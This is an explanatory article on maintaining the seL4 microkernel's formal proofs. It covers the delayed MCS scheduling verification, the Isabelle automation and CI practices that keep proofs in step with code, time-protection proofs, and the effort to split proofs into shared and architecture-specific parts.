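The first forecasts were optimistic. In early 2018, Gernot Heiser wrote in *Paper describing temporal integrity / MCS scheduling support* that he expected the proof to be complete "sometime next year", but he did not guarantee it. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Project Roadmap* later deferred functional correctness to the last quarter of 2020. According to Heiser (2022) in *The seL4 Report*, the team finished the design-level proof in January 2022, with the C proof still to come.

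The design also changed while the proof was under way. The roadmap warned users of small changes to the interface because verification often finds flaws in a feature or influences its design. For example, the developers revised how MCS handles refills. Anna Lyons, answering questions from Sudvarg (2021) in *Sporadic Server Implementation Details*, wrote that the refill algorithm could leave the processor idle when there was work to do. A colleague was leading the work on a fix, which also had to withstand threads that deliberately tried to exploit it.

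Money was another constraint. *seL4® verification roadmap* (Kolanski, Andronick and Klein, 2022) reported funding for only the start of the C proof. Money was still needed to finish it, to carry over the security, binary and start-up proofs, and to port the work to other architectures. Heiser also described the MCS verification as "not fully funded yet" in a later comment under *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021).

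seL4's list of verified configurations still had the C proof for RISC-V in progress in May 2026, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* gave the third quarter of 2027 for completing the C verification of MCS. Proofcraft announced the RISC-V proof on 29 June 2026, more than a year before that date, although the date may also allow for the Arm port.

That port, to AArch64, is part of PROVERS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Proofcraft takes part as a member of the INSPECTA team, and the abstract for its talk at the seL4 Summit (2024) lists more automation of verification as one of its aims. As of 30 October 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* had not reported a completed MCS proof for AArch64. The last published status also listed the C proof for 32-bit Arm as unfinished.

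Proofcraft calls the effort for RISC-V "considerable" but gives no figure, and neither the roadmaps nor the summit talks give a total in person-years. Earlier changes allow a rough estimate. At the rate at which reply capabilities were verified, a 15% change would take at least three person-years. The square law that Matichuk and colleagues found gives a similar result, since 15% more definitions would mean about 32% more proof, or 3.5 person-years on top of the original 11. Neither estimate accounts for design revisions or for keeping two versions of the proof up to date.

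The C proof for the MCS extension came nearly four and a half years after the design-level proof, whereas the C proof for the original kernel took three person-years. Funding was very uncertain in 2022, so a lack of staff probably explains much of that gap. The eight years since 2018 are therefore a poor measure of how hard MCS was to verify.

### Two kernels in parallel

In 2018 Lyons and colleagues planned for MCS to replace the main version of the kernel as soon as its proof was complete. Until then, MCS had to stay in a separate branch or an unverified configuration, because the project's rules did not allow unverified features to affect verified configurations. The team therefore had to maintain two versions of the kernel, one with MCS and one without.

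By 2022 the proofs without MCS covered 32-bit Arm, RISC-V and x86-64, with AArch64 under way, and the MCS proofs were in progress on 32-bit Arm and RISC-V. Kolanski and colleagues describe two problems with this arrangement. The MCS proofs were in a separate branch, so the team could not easily use improvements to the general proof framework there without redoing the work. Any kernel change, including an optimisation, also meant updating the proofs for all the verified configurations. A change to code shared by the MCS and non-MCS kernels could therefore require repairs to both sets of proofs, even if it had nothing to do with time.

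The RISC-V result does not end this double maintenance. Kolanski and colleagues say MCS can become the default once all the existing proofs also hold for it, and the number of existing proofs keeps growing. In August 2026, for example, Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for the AArch64 kernel without MCS, and that proof must now also hold for the MCS kernel before the team can retire the older one.

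### What users could rely on in the meantime

People used MCS long before its proof was complete. Lyons and colleagues reported in 2018 that it was already being deployed in several critical systems, while the pre-release notes described the branch as "not verified". The functional correctness theorem for the original kernel did not apply to an MCS build, even for functions the two versions shared.

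Users did have test results. In one experiment, Lyons and colleagues ran Linux at high priority, with a program that used all the processor time it could get, alongside a network server at low priority. Linux had a period of 10 milliseconds. As they raised its budget from 1 to 9 milliseconds, the server's longest response time followed the budget exactly. The server missed its deadlines only when Linux had the full 10 milliseconds. This is good evidence that budgets work in ordinary use, but such a test is unlikely to reach rare combinations of events.

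The forum thread *MCS charging interaction with ARM VCPU faults causes a kernel crash* describes one of these combinations, which a user found on Arm with hypervisor mode. An interrupt for a virtual machine arrived just as the current thread's budget was running out. The budget check put the thread into a scheduling queue. The kernel then treated the interrupt as a fault, sent a message to the thread's fault handler and blocked the thread, which was still in the queue. When the scheduler later chose the blocked thread, the kernel crashed.

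In the crash, the kernel broke the rule introduced with Benno scheduling, that the queues contain only runnable threads. Gerwin Klein replied that the team had proved this rule for MCS on the abstract specification, but without hypervisor mode. A related condition, that the current thread is never in a queue when the kernel starts or finishes an operation, also held without hypervisor mode, but he did not think anyone had proved it. The verified RISC-V configuration also lacks hypervisor mode, but the verified AArch64 configuration has it, so a port that keeps hypervisor mode will have to cover this path.

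The design-level proof of 2022 gave users some further assurance, but not about the C code. Assurance about the C code came in June 2026, and only for the verified RISC-V configuration. Sillitoe (2026) points out in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* that even this proof establishes only that the kernel behaves as specified, not that it does so in time. The budget invariant depends on a figure for the kernel's worst-case execution time (WCET), and only a separate timing analysis can show that the figure is high enough.

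## Which tools and working practices keep the proof in step with the code?

As long as seL4 has versions with and without MCS, one edit to shared code can break both sets of proofs on several architectures. The team reduces the repair work by writing proofs that still work unaltered after many changes, and by finding out early which changes will break them. In *Proof Robustness in the seL4® verification*, Klein and Kolanski (2021) sort these methods into types, automation, abstraction, modularity and process, and give the limits of each. They consider changes to the kernel code, changes to the proofs themselves (such as adding a property or tidying an old argument), and new releases of Isabelle.

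### Types

A type determines which values an expression can have, and Isabelle checks types automatically. Klein and Kolanski use the example of address-space identifiers, which may have at most 7 bits. If the specification represents them as ordinary machine words, this limit is an invariant that the team must prove for every operation. A 7-bit type, with values from 0 to 127, rules out invalid identifiers, so the team doesn't have to prove the invariant.

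Types can also restrict what a function does. One type might mark a function as read-only, and another might allow it to change only threads. Functions of the second type then preserve any property that depends only on page tables, without a separate proof for each function.

Adding a new type to an existing proof means changing the proof, which may take more work than the type saves. A 7-bit word, for instance, is awkward to write in Haskell. Some conditions are also too complex for the type system. The rule that a scheduler bit is set exactly when its queue contains a thread connects two data structures, so a type for either one alone cannot express it.

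### Automation with `wp` and `crunch`

seL4's *Abstract Spec Invariant Proof* explains that the team states and proves the kernel's invariants in a Hoare logic. The basic statement is a triple, written {P} f {Q}, which means that if P holds before the function f runs, Q holds afterwards. In the simplest case, f preserves an invariant P if {P} f {P} is true.

The proof method `wp`, short for "weakest precondition", works backwards through a function. Suppose a function adds 1 to a counter n and then calls g, which never changes n. The engineer wants to prove that n ≤ 10 at the end.

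1. An existing lemma about g shows that n ≤ 10 after g if n ≤ 10 before it.
2. Before the addition, the condition is therefore n + 1 ≤ 10, or n ≤ 9.
3. The engineer now has to show only that the precondition in the triple implies n ≤ 9.

The proof script can be very short because `wp` finds the lemma about g automatically. If a programmer later adds a call to another function, h, the same script still works as long as a suitable lemma about h exists. A script that applied each lemma by name would need editing.

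A kernel with hundreds of functions and many invariants needs a huge number of such lemmas, most of them routine. The `crunch` command states and proves them in bulk. Given a line such as `crunches f, g for aligned: P`, it tries to prove that f and g preserve P. It unfolds the definition of f, finds the functions that f calls, and repeats this for each one. It stops at functions that already have a suitable lemma or whose definitions contain no further calls to examine. Then it works back up the call tree, proving each function's lemma with `wp`, Isabelle's simplifier and the lemmas it has just proved. If a function preserves P only under an extra condition, `crunch` can add that condition to the lemmas for the function's callers.

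If someone adds a call to h inside g, the original line can prove the lemma for h as well. It fails only if h affects P or the argument is too hard for the tool, and in both cases an engineer has to look at h. *Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs* (Bourke, Daum and colleagues, 2012) reports that the seL4 proofs contained 22,000 lemmas stated by people, and 95,000 including those generated by tools. Mistakes in these tools cannot produce false theorems, because Isabelle's small trusted core checks every step they take.

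Engineers can also package a recurring series of steps as a new proof method. Eisbach is a language for writing such methods, and the l4v README, in a copy on ecosyste.ms, lists a prototype of it among the repository's libraries. A custom method might, for example, alternate `wp` and the simplifier until neither makes progress. If the method later needs another step, the team changes its definition without editing the scripts that use it.

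When a powerful automated method fails during a proof repair, it may leave a goal that looks nothing like the original. Bourke and colleagues therefore built single-step versions of their automated methods so that an engineer could see where the search went wrong.

Klein and Kolanski add that building such tools requires more expertise than writing proofs by hand, and some foresight about which changes are coming. They still found many seL4 proof scripts too long for what they prove. In 2021, full automation was "not there yet" for kernels, and automatic proof repair, which AI proof tools now attempt, was only beginning.

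### Abstraction and modularity

The refinement proof itself helps protect the security proofs from code changes, because it means they don't have to refer to the C code directly. This is why the scheduler bitmap required no changes to the security proofs. The same principle applies to individual proof scripts.

Many proofs need the size of a kernel object, such as a page table, which the kernel stores as a power of two. A script can cite a single definition by name, such as Klein and Kolanski's example `PT_16_bit_def`, or it can cite `bit_sizes`, a named collection of all such facts. If a developer replaces the page table definition with one that has a different name and changes the size from 2¹⁰ to 2¹² bytes, every script that cites the old name fails, while scripts that cite `bit_sizes` pick up the new fact once the developer has added it to the collection. The team can also use a custom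 method, `unfold_bit_size`, so that scripts don't depend on how the simplifier uses the collection. Neither technique helps if an argument relied on the specific number 1,024.

Klein and Kolanski warn that designing a good abstraction takes experience and that a change which breaks it can require a great deal of work. They also name multicore and MCS, which affects nearly every system call, as changes where an abstraction can hide little.

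Modularity limits how far a repair can spread. The largest example is the arch-split, which separates the proofs shared by all architectures from those specific to each one. Smaller examples are the libraries for machine words and for `wp`, and the tool that translates C into Isabelle. The team can maintain all of these independently of the kernel proofs. But Klein and Kolanski acknowledge that modularity can conflict with code structure and performance.

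### From a code change to a matching proof

Many kernel changes come from people who do not work on verification. They may want to support a new board or add a feature outside the verified configurations. These changes should not affect the proofs, but contributors sometimes alter shared code by accident. The seL4 project therefore needs an easy way to tell contributors whether they have changed anything the proofs cover.

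seL4's *Pull Requests* sets the rule for the kernel's main branch, called master. A change can enter it only if the author can show that the proofs still hold or someone has updated them. A pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change, goes through the following steps.

1. Automated checks compile the kernel and test whether the C code stays within the subset of the language that the proof tools accept.
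2. The "preprocess" test produces the C file for each verified configuration before and after the change and compares the two. According to seL4's *ci actions*, it compares syntax trees, the structures a compiler builds from source text, so a difference in spacing does not count. If the trees are the same, the proofs will still succeed.
3. If they differ, the proofs may or may not break. A reviewer can add the label "proof-test", which makes a server run the current proofs against the changed code.
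4. If the proofs fail, the author can submit a repair to the l4v repository or ask the verification team for help. For a large change, the seL4 Foundation helps to look for funding or volunteers.

The preprocess test is deliberately conservative. Klein (2020) explained on the seL4 mailing list that the test detects a difference for many small changes that do not break the proof. He had wanted a failed test to start a proof run automatically, but GitHub's machines did not have enough memory. The project later rented servers from Amazon for this purpose.

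While repairing the proof, engineers can replace broken steps with the placeholder "sorry", as they did with bound notifications. If a statement assumed this way turns out to be false, any work built on it may have to be redone. Isabelle's batch builds therefore reject "sorry" by default. The December 2025 release lost this safeguard because of a mix-up in build options, according to *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1* (Makarius, 2026), which announced a replacement a month later. A regression test run on the faulty release with default settings could have accepted an unfinished proof.

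The kernel and its proofs are in separate repositories, so matching changes to the two cannot arrive at exactly the same moment. *The seL4 GitHub Test Suite* (Klein, 2022) describes a manifest file that lists one revision of each repository. A server updates the manifest only after that combination of revisions has passed its tests. Another test, ProofSync, fails when the newest kernel needs a manual proof update.

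Suppose the manifest pairs kernel revision 10 with proof revision 7. Kernel revision 11 changes only an unverified board, so after a successful proof run the manifest pairs it with the same proofs. Kernel revision 12 requires a proof repair, which is made in proof revision 8. Until that revision passes, the manifest keeps listing kernel 11 with proof 7, and anyone who needs verified code should use that pair rather than the newest revision of each repository. A successful proof run also starts the binary verification tools.

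### Running times

The l4v README recommends 4 GB of memory for almost all the proofs and about 16 GB for those involving the C refinement. Adding processor cores helps up to about eight. The project rents larger machines, with 16 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory each, and ran five of them in parallel in 2022. Each run covers 10 to 50 separate groups of proofs.

| Proof run | Date | Time | Source |
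|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, about 390,000 lines | 2012 | 8 hours | Bourke and colleagues |
| Full build on a rented machine | 2022 | 3–4 hours | Klein |
| Three long runs on the main branch | July–August 2025 | 3 h 1 min to 3 h 11 min | seL4 |
| Scheduled run with standard Isabelle | August 2025 | 4 h 20 min | seL4 |

The proof base has more than doubled since 2012, so the shorter times reflect faster machines and better use of them. Each run now handles one architecture, and the servers store finished parts of the proof so that later runs can skip what has not changed. Stored results could hide a fault, so in 2021 Klein added a weekly run that starts without them, according to the *Commit Graph*. He also added the scheduled "external" run, which uses the standard release of Isabelle, because the team's regular runs used an internal version.

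Three hours is acceptable for a final check but far too long for someone trying out an idea. An engineer typically edits a proof, lets Isabelle process it, reads the remaining goals and edits again. To see the effect of changing a basic definition several hundred files later, the engineer has to wait for Isabelle to process everything in between.

Bourke and colleagues describe two ways to shorten this wait. Isabelle can skip proofs and accept the lemmas provisionally, so users can quickly see whether an edit helps with the problem they are working on. The team also built a cache that tracks the statements and definitions each theorem depends on. If none of them has changed, the theorem must still be provable, so the tool skips its proof. The cache does not check whether the skipped script would still run, which may also depend on the settings of automated methods. Even with proofs skipped,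 Isabelle could take tens of minutes to read all the definitions and lemma statements.

Other large proofs have the same problem. In *The Burden of Proof*, Tan, Donaldson and colleagues verified a protocol that keeps processor caches consistent. Their invariant grew to nearly 800 parts and produced over 54,000 proof obligations. Getting the invariant right took dozens of attempts, so they had to build their own tools to iterate quickly.

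### A proof that nobody knows in full

Bourke and colleagues draw on two large Isabelle verifications, seL4 and Verisoft, to argue that such proofs differ in kind from small ones because no single person can understand all the details at once. Existing lemmas become hard to find, so the seL4 team built a search tool that matches patterns in theorems, and another that warns engineers when they restate a lemma that someone has already proved. Isabelle could search only the files it had loaded, so the team also put a search page for the nightly build on the web. People still kept duplicating existing proofs despite these tools.

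Part of the reason was that lemmas were left in the wrong files. An engineer in the middle of a specialised proof often needed a general lemma that belonged in an earlier file. Moving it there meant rechecking everything in between, so people left it where it was with a comment such as "FIXME: move". The team wrote a tool called Levity that moved these lemmas overnight. It placed each one as early as its dependencies allowed and replayed its proof there to check that it still worked.

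The team ran Levity several times in the project's final months but never made it a permanent part of the build. Some lemmas could not be moved because related ones lacked the comment, and each round of moves required a second full build to check the result. Levity also relied on Isabelle internals. By the time the team wanted to release it for the latest Isabelle version, several essential functions had disappeared, and the developers had to rewrite the tool.

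Up to six people could work on one part of the seL4 proof at the same time, because one engineer could prove a property for some functions while another worked on different functions or a different property. Bourke and colleagues recommend stating the final theorem first and testing continuously that the pieces still fit together. Conventions for naming and documentation lasted only a few months unless a person or a test enforced them. Bourke and colleagues speculate that engineers get used to a machine flagging their errors.

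The paper ends with three lessons, which the survey *QED at Large* (2020) repeats in its account of proof effort. Automation is crucial because it shortens scripts and frees people to work on the hard parts. Search tools become more important as the number of facts grows. Anything that shortens the cycle of editing and checking improves productivity, even if it temporarily gives up soundness, as skipping proofs does. Engineers can safely take such shortcuts at their desks only because a slower, full check runs later on the server.

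### Upgrading Isabelle

A change to Isabelle can break the proofs even when the kernel stays the same. A new release may rename a library lemma or change how an automated method searches. *Why the Proof Fails in Different Versions of Theorem Provers*, an empirical study of such failures in Isabelle, describes them as frequent and as an obstacle to sharing results.

Isabelle has one or two releases a year, so a four-year project could face four to eight significant updates. The seL4 team upgraded roughly once a year. Verisoft stayed with the 2005 version and set aside money to copy important new features into it. Bourke and colleagues consider Verisoft's policy suitable for a project with a fixed end date, and regular upgrades better for a proof that people will maintain for a long time. A team that never upgrades would eventually depend on a tool that nobody else uses or repairs.

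The style of a proof affects how easy it is to upgrade. Isabelle supports plain scripts, which list commands in order, and structured proofs, which also state the intermediate facts. Structured proofs are easier to repair when automation changes, because a failure stays within one step. However, they need more edits when a definition changes, because the stated facts mention it more often. Neither project found a clear overall advantage for either style, and both mixed the two.

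### The Haskell layer

Some of the maintenance work comes from the Haskell prototype, which the developers originally ran to try out the design. By 2020, according to *Adapting to demand* (Brecknell, 2020), nobody ran it any more, and it served mainly to generate the design specification. The l4v README still describes a Haskell model "kept in sync with the C code". A change such as the scheduler bitmap therefore needs both a Haskell and a C version, although only the C version will run.

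The Haskell layer also complicates the first refinement step. Brecknell argues that this step should be a pure data refinement, in which both specifications do the same things and differ only in how they represent the data, for example as a tree or as a linked list. In practice the team also spends time on peculiarities of the Haskell prototype. For example, if the prototype makes two checks in a different order from the abstract specification, the proof must show that the order does not matter, even though no user will ever encounter the prototype.

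Brecknell plans to share more text between the two specifications and eventually remove the Haskell. The goal is a single specification with settings for the page-table structure, for optional features such as virtualisation, and for the level of detail in the data. One proof of the invariants and one proof of the first refinement step would then cover all the variants. He thinks mixed-criticality scheduling and multicore can't be handled through such settings.

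It is hard to say how much work removing the design-level layer would save, because most properties in its proof concern invariants, which the team would need anyway. The team would also have to rework a large part of the existing proof before saving anything. Brecknell thinks the original decision to include the layer was right when the priority was to finish a first proof.

### Time protection and the limits of reuse

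A project at UNSW Sydney shows what can happen when a change conflicts with an assumption made throughout the proof base. The existing confidentiality proof does not cover timing leaks. One program can fill a processor cache with its own data, let another program run, and then time how long rereading the data takes. A slow read means that the other program displaced some of that data from the cache, revealing its memory accesses.

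Time protection is a set of kernel mechanisms that prevent this. The kernel gives each domain its own part of the large caches outside the core. When it switches domains, it resets the caches and other hidden state inside the core, then waits until a fixed time so that the length of the reset reveals nothing.

To prove that this works, the team needs to know which memory the kernel accesses. The exact sequence can't be known, because compilers and processors reorder accesses. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison et al., 2023) instead uses a set of "touched addresses", which contains everything the kernel might have accessed since the last domain switch. The set can include addresses the kernel didn't access, such as the whole of an object when the kernel read only one field. The security argument requires only that the set stays within the current domain's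 part of memory, apart from a little shared kernel data that must be handled separately.

None of the seL4 proofs was designed for this use, and the kernel's developers had once considered such a proof infeasible. Buckley and colleagues therefore tried to disturb the existing proofs as little as possible. They put the caches and the clock into a separate model and proved a general theorem that this extended model leaks nothing through timing if the kernel keeps the addresses it touches within the right partition, performs domain switches correctly, and satisfies the rest of its confidentiality property. They added only one field to the seL4 specification, to hold the set of touched addresses. This field is "ghost state", which exists only for the proof and does not affect the running kernel.

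This small addition broke many proofs. Looking up a kernel object now adds its address to the set, so an operation that used to leave the state unchanged now changes it. Hundreds of lemmas relied on the old behaviour. For example, the lemma that reading a thread's priority leaves the state unchanged became false. Proofs that used such lemmas to reorder steps, or to show that a fact still held after a read, then failed too.

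Buckley and colleagues responded with a weaker lemma, that the state is the same except for the set of touched addresses. They also identified properties that do not depend on this set. A function that changes only the set must preserve them, so one general argument could repair many proofs. In 2023 the team was still repairing the invariants and had made no significant progress on the refinement proofs, which must show that the kernel never accesses an address before adding it to the set.

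The approach used abstraction and modularity, and the separate model kept hardware details out of the old proofs. But the field had to go into functions that almost everything else uses. The read-only property had protected thousands of lines of proof from other changes, so dealing with its loss took a lot of work.

The team has since changed its method. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) cites two student theses from November 2025, one on refining how seL4 accounts for touched addresses and one on updating the invariants. In his abstract for the seL4 Summit (seL4, 2026), Sison announces "a crucial rethink" of how to verify a key aspect of time protection down to the C code, which he says has eliminated the main cause of the breakages in the existing correctness proofs. The abstract does not explain the new method. The thesis titles suggest that the team changed where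 or how it records the addresses, but this is a guess. The verification of time protection is still in progress.

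## How are the proofs divided into shared and architecture-specific parts?

Engineers often have to repeat a proof repair for every architecture. In a July 2025 change to l4v, *refine+crefine*, Kolanski edited the proof about the point where a long kernel operation checks for waiting interrupts, replacing `wp` with `wpsimp`, a method that also runs the simplifier. He had to make this edit five times because the C proof had five nearly identical copies of the lemma, one for each architecture. The arch-split is meant to keep a single copy of whatever the architectures share.

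### Separate code, tangled proofs

The 2009 proof covered only 32-bit Arm, but its developers had separated general code from architecture-specific code from the start. Brecknell explains that they treated virtual memory as architecture-specific and almost everything else, such as threads and messages, as general. The C kernel, the Haskell prototype, the abstract specification and the definitions of the invariants all followed this division.

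The proofs did not follow this division. A general lemma about capabilities might rely on a lemma about Arm page tables, which relied on another general lemma. This caused no problems with only one architecture. But when the team wanted to verify hypervisor mode, x86-64 and RISC-V as well, it could not simply extract and reuse the general lemmas.

In *Architecture Split*, part of l4v's documentation, the seL4 developers reject copying all the proofs and repairing whatever fails, because so much of the material is nearly the same on every architecture. They still used this approach for the refinement proofs. In January 2017 the team moved the design-level proof into a folder for 32-bit Arm. By June it had copied the files into a second folder for Arm with hypervisor mode, where it replaced broken steps with "sorry" and then repaired them. After the team added x86-64, the directory for this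 proof contained three architecture folders and a README, with no shared proof files.

Copying gets a new architecture started quickly, but every later change to general kernel code then requires a repair in each copy.

### Splitting `CSpace_AI`

The team tried a different approach on the abstract invariants. One of the files it split was `CSpace_AI`, which contains invariant proofs about capability spaces, the structures in which the kernel stores each program's capabilities. In the old file, architecture-specific and general lemmas alternated. The following four lemmas are a simplified illustration, in which each one depends on the one before:

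- **A1 (Arm):** Reducing the rights of a capability for an Arm page table does not change which table it refers to.
- **G1 (general):** Reducing the rights of any capability does not change which object it refers to.
- **A2 (Arm):** Copying a capability with reduced rights keeps the Arm page tables consistent with the capabilities for them.
- **G2 (general):** Copying a capability with reduced rights preserves all the kernel's invariants.

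Moving A1 and A2 into an Arm file does not work. The general file would need A1 from the Arm file, the Arm file would need G1 from the general file, and Isabelle does not let two files import each other. At first the team split such files into three, in this order: a "Pre" file with the general material that the Arm file needed, the Arm file, and a file with the remaining general lemmas. But the four lemmas above would need four files, and a longer chain would need more. The developers now advise against this pattern, although several "Pre" files remain, including `CSpacePre_AI`.

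The newer pattern uses locales. A locale is a named context in Isabelle in which an author can assume certain facts and prove others from them. Anyone who later proves the assumptions for a particular case can "interpret" the locale and obtain all its results for that case. With locales, the example needs only two files:

1. In the shared file `CSpace_AI`, the engineer sets up a locale that assumes A1, and proves G1 inside it.
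2. A second locale extends the first and also assumes A2. The engineer proves G2 there.
3. In the Arm file `ArchCSpace_AI`, which imports the shared file, the engineer proves A1 from the Arm definitions and interprets the first locale. G1 is now an ordinary theorem for Arm.
4. The engineer uses G1 to prove A2, then interprets the second locale and obtains G2.

The argument is not circular, because the proof of A1 does not use G1, and the proof of A2 uses only results that Isabelle has already accepted. To add RISC-V, an engineer writes a new version of steps 3 and 4 and does not change the shared file. Isabelle rejects the interpretation if any assumption lacks a proof, so the locale assumptions also serve as a list of what the engineer must prove for a port.

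Brecknell counts these explicit assumptions and the large number of shared proofs among the benefits of the split. He also admits that the team mostly turned whatever the old proofs needed into assumptions, rather than looking for nicer abstractions. As a result, the interface between the two sides is larger than it would have been in a fresh design.

### The `Arch` namespace

The shared files also need a way to mention things that every architecture has but defines differently. Suppose `table_bits` is the size of a page table, written as a power of two. It is 10 on 32-bit Arm and 12 on 64-bit RISC-V. A general proof about memory might need to know that a page table always fills a whole number of 16-byte blocks. In outline, without the proofs, the two files would contain:

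```
(* shared file *)
locale Tables =
  assumes large_enough: "4 ≤ table_bits"

lemma (in Tables) whole_blocks: "16 dvd 2 ^ table_bits"

(* 32-bit Arm file *)
lemma (in Arch) large_enough: "4 ≤ table_bits"
interpretation Tables
```

Here `dvd` means "divides". The general lemma follows from the assumption because 16 is 2⁴. The Arm file proves the assumption from the value 10, and a RISC-V file would prove it from the value 12. Assumptions in the real proofs can be just as small. For example, one shared file assumes that the operation `clearMemoryVM` does nothing in the model, and the Arm proof is one line that unfolds the definition. Before the split, the general proof unfolded the Arm definition directly.

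`Arch` is a locale too, but it has no parameters or assumptions. The team uses it only as a namespace, to keep architecture-specific names separate from general ones. It has the same name on every architecture, so shared files never have to refer to a particular architecture. The environment variable `L4V_ARCH` selects the folder Isabelle loads. If it is set to `ARM`, a shared file that imports `ArchCSpace_AI` gets the Arm version.

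Inside the `Arch` locale, Arm definitions get names beginning with `ARM`, so an engineer who sees one in a shared file knows at once that something is wrong. If the shared proofs need a name, a "requalify" command makes it available to them without its definition. The shared file in the example can therefore use `table_bits` but can't easily rely on its value being 10.

Some names appear in both the shared and architecture-specific parts. For example, the general function `deriveCap` handles every capability and calls an architecture-specific `deriveCap` for things like page tables. In the shared proofs, the second function is written `Arch.deriveCap`. Introducing this namespace broke many existing proofs because it lengthened the full names they used. The developers could repair these by search and replace, but they also gave the abstract and Haskell specifications separate prefixes, `ARM_A`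 and `ARM_H`, so that references would still work after the next reorganisation of the files.

The developers call this separation a "soft" abstraction. An engineer can open the `Arch` locale in the middle of a shared proof and use Arm definitions there. The developers allow this so that people can get one architecture working before they think about the others, and they expect someone to clean up afterwards. The team also opened `Arch` around whole blocks of proofs it had not yet split, marking them "FIXME: arch-split". Each such opening takes Isabelle about 7.5 seconds in the middle of the invariant proofs, so the developers now prefer commands that fetch individual names.

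### How far the split has come

The team began splitting the invariant proofs in 2016 and described the work as "quick and dirty" in a change log entry that April. The first full split came during the invariant proof for 32-bit Arm with hypervisor mode. In an early version of the documentation, the team wrote of the wider goal that "we're not there yet", since only the abstract specification and its invariants had really been split. According to the current version, some work has also been done on the design specification, but many other proofs are still duplicated.

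By July 2025, the invariant proofs included 44 shared files and folders for five architectures (seL4, 2025). Klein and Kolanski described this split as effective in 2021, when only part of the proof used it, but they gave no figure for the work it saved.

| Layer | State of the split at the last published evidence |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | done |
| Abstract invariants | done |
| Design specification | partly done |
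| Design-level refinement proof | under way, file by file |
| C refinement proof | still largely duplicated |

In October 2024 McInerney listed the split as one of Proofcraft's five main areas of work. It was finished for the invariants and in progress for the refinement proofs. Kolanski's July 2025 change to `Machine_R`, a file about basic machine operations in the design-level proof, gives an idea of the pace. All five copies of the file contained the same definition and lemma, about properties that do not depend on how the model represents interrupts. Kolanski moved both into a new 27-line shared file. Each copy became an architecture-specific file called `ArchMachine_R`, which kept the lemmas about individual machine operations. Other files in the same proof still opened `Arch` around large blocks.

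There is little public evidence of progress after that. The seL4 Foundation's verification roadmap listed four projects in March 2026, and the split was not one of them. No talk in the 2026 seL4 summit programme is about it either. Work may well have continued without publicity, because splitting a proof adds no theorem or feature that a customer would notice, and the team can do it in small steps between other projects. But by late 2026, no one had announced that the refinement proofs were fully split.

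The C proof is likely to be the hardest layer to share. Isabelle generates a separate model from each configuration's preprocessed C file, so even a general lemma is about a different model on each architecture. Brecknell's plan for proofs that cover every variant at once extends only to the first refinement step, and he says only "We'll see" about doing the same for the C proof.

### One function for page tables

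Even a complete split would leave each architecture with many proofs of its own. According to Brecknell, almost all of these concern virtual memory, and all the proofs about virtual memory are architecture-specific. He therefore wants a general theory of page tables, with each architecture as a special case. The idea came from the RISC-V port, because RISC-V page tables have the same structure at every level.

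On 64-bit RISC-V, in the format that seL4 uses, there are three levels of tables with 512 entries each. To translate an address *v*, the processor starts with the table at level 2. At level *l* it reads the entry with this number:

*index(l, v) = ⌊v / 2^(12 + 9l)⌋ mod 512*

The entry may point to a table at the next level down or directly to a page of memory. Following these entries is called a page-table walk, and for a table *T* it can be defined as follows:

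*walk(l, T, v): let e be entry number index(l, v) of T. If l > 0 and e points to another table T′, the result is walk(l − 1, T′, v). Otherwise the result is e, together with its level l.*

For an ordinary page of 4 KB, the walk goes through all three levels. For a 2 MB page it stops at level 1.

Because the function is recursive, engineers can prove things about it by induction, using one argument for any number of levels. For example, they can show that the walk reads only valid tables if the first table is valid and every entry that points to a table points to a valid one. At level 0, the walk reads one table, which is valid by assumption. At any higher level, it reads a valid table and then either stops or continues from another valid table one level down, where the claim already holds.

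The page-table walk is an ordinary mathematical function that depends only on the page-table entries, whereas most operations in the specification are written as sequences of steps that read and change the kernel state. An operation that changes threads or endpoints but no page-table entry therefore leaves the result of every walk unchanged. The team can use the same function in the specification to define what the kernel does and in the invariants to state what must remain true.

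The tables on 32-bit Arm are much less regular. Without hypervisor mode, the upper table has 4,096 entries and the lower one 256, and their entries have different formats. Some large pages also take up 16 consecutive entries, which must match. The proofs for 32-bit Arm, with and without hypervisor mode, therefore need an extra invariant that these entries match, and every kernel operation must preserve it.

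Klein and Kolanski report that the regular structure of the page tables made the RISC-V proof much faster to complete, but don't say by how much. The page tables may not account for all of the improvement, because RISC-V differed from earlier ports in other ways and the team had more experience by then.

In 2020 Brecknell planned to extend the approach to x86-64 first and then to Arm. The general theory would take the format of a page-table entry as a parameter, and he wrote that other architectures would "just" (his quotation marks) need to supply theirs. x86-64 is a natural next step because its tables also have 512 entries each, at four levels.

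64-bit Arm has moved in this direction. The kernel once had separate C types for the upper levels of its page tables, and an August 2025 entry in the *Commit Graph* concerns the last leftovers of two of them. A recursive walk is simpler if all the tables have one type. However, the AArch64 specifications still distinguish more than one kind of page table and need ghost state to record which kind each entry belongs to. The 2026 roadmap mentions no such conversion for x86-64 or 32-bit Arm. None of the 44 shared invariant files has a name that suggests a general theory of page tables, so the RISC-V approach seems to have spread mainly as a pattern for engineers to follow in each architecture's folder.

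### What sharing does not save

The architectures share the text of a general proof, but Isabelle must check it separately for each one. In the example above, `table_bits` is a constant with one definition in an Arm build and another in a RISC-V build. The namespace hides the definition, but it does not make `table_bits` a parameter that could have any value. A theorem from the Arm build is therefore about Arm, and Isabelle cannot reuse it for RISC-V. seL4 lists seven verification platforms, two of them for MCS. An engineer who edits a shared invariant file has to check it on the five non-MCS platforms, and a script that works on four may fail on the fifth.

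The boundary between shared and architecture-specific proofs also needs maintenance. When the team added the Arm-only capability for software-generated interrupts, the team changed what the shared proofs require of each architecture's treatment of the capability derivation tree, and so also had to adjust the invariant proofs for x86-64 and RISC-V.

Dependencies between files cause some of the rechecking. In *Question about ASpec → ExecSpec session dependency and shared-types design choice*, a 2026 seL4 mailing-list thread, a participant points out that the abstract specification builds on the whole design specification just to obtain a few shared types. Any edit to the Haskell side therefore makes Isabelle recheck the abstract specification and its invariants. The participant suggests moving the 12 files involved into a common base, so that only edits to those files would trigger this rechecking.

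Word size is harder to handle because it affects general kernel structures as well as page tables. The scheduler bitmap, for example, fills eight words on a 32-bit processor but only four on a 64-bit one. Priority 200 is bit 8 of word 6 on the 32-bit processor and, since 200 = 3 × 64 + 8, bit 8 of word 3 on the 64-bit one. The scheduling policy is the same, but any proof written for eight words or a five-bit shift will fail.

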